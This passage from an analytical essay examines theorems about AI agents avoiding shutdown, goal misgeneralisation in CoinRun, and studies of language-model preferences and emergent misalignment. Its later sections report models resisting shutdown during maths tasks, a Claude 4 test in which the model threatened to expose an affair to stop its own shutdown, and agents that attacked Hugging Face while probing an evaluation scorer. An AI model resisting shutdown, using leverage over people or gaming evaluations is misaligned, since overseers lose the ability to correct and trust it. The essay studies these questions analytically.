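The swapped goals must also stay in the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar argue that they do, because the agent never visited these states in training, so their rewards don't affect whether a goal is in the set. They assume only that the agent can't get from the new situation back to a training state, but their argument needs another condition. If an action the agent never took led from a training level to Room A, a large reward in Room A could make that action the best one, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the training data. This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, since no action moves the coin.

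The assumption that rewards are never negative matters more. If the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4 in any order, shutting down is optimal in all 24 versions, because it gives a total of at least −3.6 and no room gives more than −9. Someone who applies the theorem to a real system is therefore assuming that most of the system's options won't have negative rewards.

### Equal weights in a smaller set

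Krakovna and Kramar conclude that n/(n + 1) of training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Treating that fraction as a probability requires drawing a goal uniformly from the compatible set, which isn't strictly possible. Multiplying all the rewards in a compatible goal by any positive number gives another compatible goal, so the set is unbounded and has no uniform probability distribution.

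A weaker assumption is enough, because the shuffling argument from the Pac-Man example gives the same share, apart from ties, under any prior that doesn't change when we rearrange the rewards of the unvisited states. So once training has removed the goals that fit the data badly, the remaining goals again have equal weights within each orbit.

CoinRun is evidence against treating all rearrangements of the rewards in unseen levels as equally likely. If they were, an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level would have no particular reason to go for a coin further left, because no training level had one there. But it goes for the coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the end would behave just as erratically when the coin moved, but it runs to the right. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on to the right all 114 times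 it reached the wall. Trained agents extend simple patterns from familiar levels to new ones, and an agent with a goal chosen at random from those compatible with its training would hardly ever do that.

It doesn't follow that trained agents accept shutdown. Suppose the moved coin were replaced with an off switch that ends the level on contact. If the agent were as indifferent to the switch as it is to the coin, it would hit the switch in roughly 59 per cent of levels, neither seeking shutdown nor avoiding it. The theorem leaves out this kind of indifference. If the switch were at the far right, the agent would shut itself down nearly every time it got that far.

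Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifying assumptions they want future work to relax. Tarsney, who mentions their theorem among others, notes that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's claim, which is meant to cover a wide range of goals and environments.

### Small changes and large ones

Some later work studies what happens when an agent's situation changes slightly, which may be more like the move from testing to real use. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start with an agent that shuts down and ask whether it would still do so in a similar environment.

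Gunter and colleagues measure how similar environments are with a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close. Suppose that in one environment, every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average, wherever it starts. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. This holds only if no other state is too similar to shutdown.

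Without that last condition, an arbitrarily small change can undo the result. For example, a robot might finish a job and then switch itself off. Suppose a standby state replaces the off state, and it pays a tiny reward and gives the robot a tiny chance of waking up to do another job. The new environment is very close to the old one, but the best policy is now to go into standby, wait and wake up. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". In their construction, every route to the real off state now leads to standby, so the robot can't shut down.

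The theorem is also limited because the permitted change may be extremely small, and an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. If every step carries a 1/N chance of switching off, any agent will shut down within N steps on average, but this would not be an adequate safety measure. A second theorem, intended mainly for language models, bounds how quickly a fixed policy can become less likely to shut down as its inputs change.

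Swapping two rewards is usually a large change by this measure. If we raise Room A's reward from 2, the first agent in the table still chooses to shut down until that reward passes 4. Nearby goals therefore also lead to shutdown, even though three quarters of the goals in the orbit don't.

Still, training doesn't guarantee a goal close to the intended one. Gunter and colleagues say their model doesn't avoid goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end of the level behave the same in training but very differently once the coin moves.

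### What makes a rearranged goal unlikely

CoinRun also bears on Thorstad's objection that permutations are "motivationally inert", since a decent person isn't lucky to have escaped a robber's values. The best reply is that something has to make the rearranged values unlikely. For a person, one obvious candidate is an upbringing among people who disapprove of robbery. An observer who can't name anything comparable for a machine has little reason to think its harmless values are secure.

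CoinRun and the maze illustrate two effects of training. It removes goals that score badly on the training levels, so no successful CoinRun agent runs to the left. It also favours some of the surviving goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that offer more frequent rewards. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and it trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

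These two influences make most rearrangements very unlikely, which supports Thorstad. But his example is misleading in one respect. A good upbringing makes robbery unlikely and kindness likely, whereas training in CoinRun made the intended goal unlikely along with nearly all the alternatives. Training can therefore reliably produce a wrong goal even when it makes random goals unlikely.

Thorstad replies that misgeneralisation lessens as systems become more capable and encounter more varied environments. He adds that no known example is nearly bad enough to support predictions of catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems. The results with varied coin positions partly support him. But the agents that ignored the coin had trained on 100,000 different levels, and the coin was at the end of every one. Training on a wide range of tasks may similarly do little to settle how a system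 treats shutdown if carrying on never conflicts with obeying in those tasks.

The remedy from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the list of plausible goals can be short. Their algorithm used 50 of the changed levels, without any rewards, to propose two goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the end. One bit of information from a person was then enough to choose between them, and the resulting agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. Without that bit, an agent that maximised the average of the two goals got it 65.42 per cent of the time, so equal weights worked reasonably well with only two goals on the list.

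### If reward isn't the goal

Krakovna and Kramar distinguish the reward function used in training from the goal the agent learns, following Turner's later view. In his 2022 forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose, for example, a reward without pizza over pizza without a reward. He argues that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents, because a reward changes the network to make whatever led to it more likely.

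In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. The CoinRun agents learned by one such method, PPO. Critics have pointed to other systems that learn to predict rewards and plan to get them, and the theorems about optimal policies may describe these systems better.

*two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, a forum post replying to Turner, distinguishes between a goal as a state to reach and a goal as a standard for judging success. A system that has stopped learning uses only the first kind of goal. In CoinRun, the agents were judged by whether they reached the coin, but they learned to head for the right-hand end.

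Suppose a programmer writes one reward for touching the coin and another for reaching the end of the level, and trains an agent on each. If the coin is always at the end, the two agents receive the same rewards at the same moments, so with the same random seed they would be identical. The same is true of any two reward functions that differ only in states the agent never visits in training, because training never uses the rewards for those states. Permuting the written reward over unvisited states therefore has no effect on the trained agent, and the theorem of Turner and Tadepalli can't apply to such permutations.

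Krakovna and Kramar permute the learned goal, and this changes behaviour. But the probability of each version of the goal depends on the biases of training, as Belrose and Pope argued.

The trained agent may not have a single goal to permute, either. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. In CoinRun the critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. If the actor had been heading for the places the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the permeable wall or come back to it, but it always went straight on. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic had learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

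Deciding whether an agent has a goal also requires a prior over goals. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward function or if it is following an arbitrary fixed rule. The calculation needs a probability for each possible reward function, and they acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, they gave equal probability to every goal of the form "reach this square", plus the goal of reaching the marked square wherever it is. Without that last goal, the prior would be uniform over a single orbit.

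The method worked well there, giving a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent with a goal, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. Weighting at most 401 goals equally makes any one goal at most 401 times less probable, while the path to the old location was millions of times more probable if the agent had a goal. So the choice of prior hardly matters once an observer has watched the agent in the new situation, but it matters a great deal for predicting beforehand whether the agent will let anyone switch it off.

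## Language-model agents: what is known of their objectives

CoinRun agents learn a single game, and their designers at least know which reward they used. A language model first learns to predict a large amount of text, and its developers then train it to behave as an assistant. People also use language models as agents that run commands and complete tasks on a computer. Nobody writes a reward for every outcome such an agent could bring about, so researchers have to infer its objectives, if it has any, from its choices.

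Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to whether every rearrangement of a language-model agent's objectives is equally likely, but none was designed to test this.

### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and made them pick one of each pair. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The researchers put each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and then fitted a utility to every outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one question to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

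P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal averages give a probability of 1/2.

The choices of larger models fitted this formula better and contained fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a parrot, the parrot to ten dollars and the ten dollars to the kayak. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options, but for the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent.

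We can't infer within-orbit weights from this coherence, because any assignment of utilities gives a consistent ranking. Swapping a model's utilities for the kayak and the asteroid would make its preferences bizarre but exactly as coherent.

If each language model's utilities were a random rearrangement of the same 500 numbers, the correlation between two models' utilities would average zero and rarely exceed 0.1. Mazeika and colleagues found instead that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, so training must heavily favour some rearrangements over others. They suspect this happens because developers train their models on much the same text. If so, the 23 models aren't independent draws from a distribution over goals, and may be closer to a single draw observed 23 times.

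In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and built a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing. A model that ranked the versions at random would agree with the ladder on half of the pairs, but the models agreed on about 97 per cent. This is strong evidence against equal weights, although one language model wrote the ladders and another screened them, so the test favoured orders that language models accept.

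The same models did much worse when they compared the seven versions with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one, but on average only 59.5 per cent of the resulting curves rose without a dip. Scores ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent and did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning switched off, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent, from smallest to largest. However, one small dip is enough to fail a curve, and most curves rose overall.

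One explanation for cycles in a model's choices is that the model has several rankings of the options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested seven models on questions about city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. No single utility function, however noisy, could explain the cycles, and a mixture of several orderings predicted new choices better. If so, even one model has a distribution over rankings, concentrated on a few of them.

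Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models' utilities had a moderate positive correlation with power that doesn't involve physical force. The larger models tended to rank coercive power low, though some capable ones didn't. An orbit count gives no reason to expect this difference, since both kinds of power keep options open. People write about the two very differently, however, and models learn from that writing.

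### How much depends on the question

The preferences are less stable than these results suggest. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while doing different jobs, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. With 50 outcomes, the average correlation between rankings from two contexts was 0.96, so each model's overall order hardly changed. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least one pair of contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed, by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair.

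Some of the outcomes concerned the model itself, such as preventing its own shutdown or being replaced. Three models ranked these in the same order in every context. For a fourth, Mistral Small 4, the correlation between its two most different contexts was only 0.40. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

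A model's weights seem to cluster around one broad ranking of outcomes, in which nuclear war is always near the bottom, while context changes the order of outcomes that are ranked close together. This makes it harder to forecast what a model will do about shutdown, because the answer may depend on the part of the ranking that changes with context.

The format of the question also affects the preferences a model states. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared lives in 11 countries and let the same model answer that it had no preference, which it did for every pair. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and the share of neutral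 answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent.

It's hard to know which format is more accurate. Developers train models to avoid saying that some lives are worth more than others, so a neutral answer might hide a bias that affects other decisions. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to allow for indifference. They noticed that models without a preference often chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split. But if the neutral answers are accurate, many outcomes are tied, and an orbit count gives no information about ties.

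A more basic worry is that these choices may not guide what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. In 51.2 per cent of cases, judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the pieces written for outcomes that the model ranked highly, a rate indistinguishable from chance.

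Pieces written after a plea for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have tried harder. Pieces written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent against pieces with no cause attached, so outcomes have some effect on the work. Mazeika and colleagues did find that their largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But answering those questions still only means giving an opinion, and a utility function that predicts a model's opinions but not its effort may not be a goal in the sense that the power-seeking theorems assume.

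### Narrow training, broad changes

Unequal weights needn't be reassuring, even if training usually produces similar and mostly inoffensive preferences. In research on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) on something narrow, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, its share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 40.7 per cent. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

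An exchangeable prior over the model's goals can't explain why the model gave no misaligned answers before the fine-tuning and many afterwards. If a medical question has one harmful answer and one harmless one, swapping their utilities leaves an exchangeable prior unchanged, even for an observer who knows that the model gives bad financial advice. The observer would therefore learn nothing about the medical answers from that advice, and would consider each equally likely to have the higher utility both before and after the fine-tuning.

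The fine-tuning also does not seem to have scrambled the model's preferences at random. The researchers found a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponds to honesty and pushed the fine-tuned model's activity in that direction. Depending on the method, this cut the misaligned share to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent and raised the honesty score above that of the original model. A change along one direction could hardly repair so much if the fine-tuning had rearranged each preference separately.

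Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs of a shared change. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. Afterwards the model answered some questions worse than others, and its internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how bad the answer would be. So the starting model partly determines which aims go wrong together.

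This complicates Thorstad's point about the robber's values. Training is unlikely to swap two values and leave everything else alone, but training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a language model behave much worse in general. The reward functions within an orbit have very unequal probabilities here, and some of the more probable ones are harmful.

### Tests of shutdown

The most direct evidence about the choice the theorems study comes from giving models a task and then announcing a shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the test he considers most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three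 most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

Those rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said this instruction took priority over all others.

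Thorstad also reports a reply from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who argued that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told three leading models that continuing to request problems would shut them down, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the resistance, and it would be wrong to read the 88 to 95 per cent as showing a drive to survive. The models had a task, shutting down meant leaving it unfinished, and nobody had given them a reason to prefer shutdown. Grok 4's 67 per cent is harder to explain this way, because the prompt had already specified which instruction took priority. An operator in a hurry may well write a less careful prompt than a researcher trying to remove every doubt.

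A few words in the prompt took GPT-5 from resisting most of the time to never resisting, while the maths problems and the possible endings stayed the same. Any count over those endings would therefore give the same majority under every prompt. The change in GPT-5's behaviour suggests that the prompt largely determines which arrangement of rewards the model acts on, and that the within-orbit weights depend on what people write. This dependence also limits what the tests can show, because in every version the model's task gave it a reason to carry on.

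Thorstad cites a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent, cause or ignore the pressing of a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, including that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, the agent reliably prevents the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown, and reliably causes it if it prefers what it expects with shutdown. Grok 4, with rates of 67 and 72 per cent, does neither reliably. Such mixed rates fit a system that interprets an unclear prompt differently from run to run better than an agent with a settled preference.

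In a test that Anthropic published alongside Claude 4, the model read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

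Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He doubts that they would resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, because Schlatter and colleagues tested only one task, with nothing harmful at stake, and because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a system might have. His caution about the evidence is reasonable. He also says the problem lies largely with one of the 13 models, which is true only when the prompt includes a request for compliance. Without that request, three models resisted about nine times in ten.

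### An experiment with permuted tasks

None of these studies estimates a distribution over goals. The rates they report vary with the model and the wording, and the shutdown tests use one task without permuting it. A better test would keep the environment fixed and permute the tasks within it.

Suppose an agent can end its session immediately or carry on and then choose one of three other endings. Researchers write a task that assigns 10, 6, 3 and 0 points to the four endings, which can be done in 24 ways. They give the agent each version many times, varying the context and the order of the options. An agent that follows its instructions ends the session immediately in the six versions where that earns 10 points and carries on in the other 18. The table shows how some other results would look.

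| Versions in which the agent carries on | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 18, in line with the points | the choice follows the task |
| 23, including five where ending the session earns most | a bias towards carrying on |
| 12, with little relation to the points | the agent doesn't understand the layout or ignores the task |

This would test whether a language-model agent is retargetable, a condition of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. The study by Schlatter and colleagues can't distinguish between the first two rows because it includes no version in which shutting down is the better way to do the task.

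Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the third row is a real possibility. They described 20 small environments in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models valued the starting situations roughly as a planner would. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work make promotion less likely. A model might therefore follow familiar associations instead of the stated points, so the researchers would have to check that it could explain the rules.

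However, a result of 18 to 6 would not support equal weights over goals, because the researchers gave each version the same number of trials. To measure the weights, they would have to remove the points and get the goals from another source. They could fine-tune many copies of one model, each on a different set of ordinary tasks that don't mention the four endings, and then ask each copy to choose between every pair of endings, with a neutral answer available. Each copy whose choices included no ties would reveal one of the 24 possible rankings.

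With equal weights, about 60 of 240 copies would rank ending the session first, give or take about seven. If 120 did, or only ten, the count would be a poor guide for this model. The full tally would also show how far the weights were from uniform. The second bound from the Pac-Man example implies that ending the session can become the more likely choice only if that distance exceeds 1/4.

The result would apply only to one starting model, and its copies would share whatever preferences it had acquired from its original training text. Using starting models from several developers would give a broader estimate, though perhaps not much broader if capable models are as alike as Mazeika and colleagues found. Someone would also have to decide whether the agent treated the three ways of carrying on as different endings, and many neutral answers between them would suggest that it didn't.
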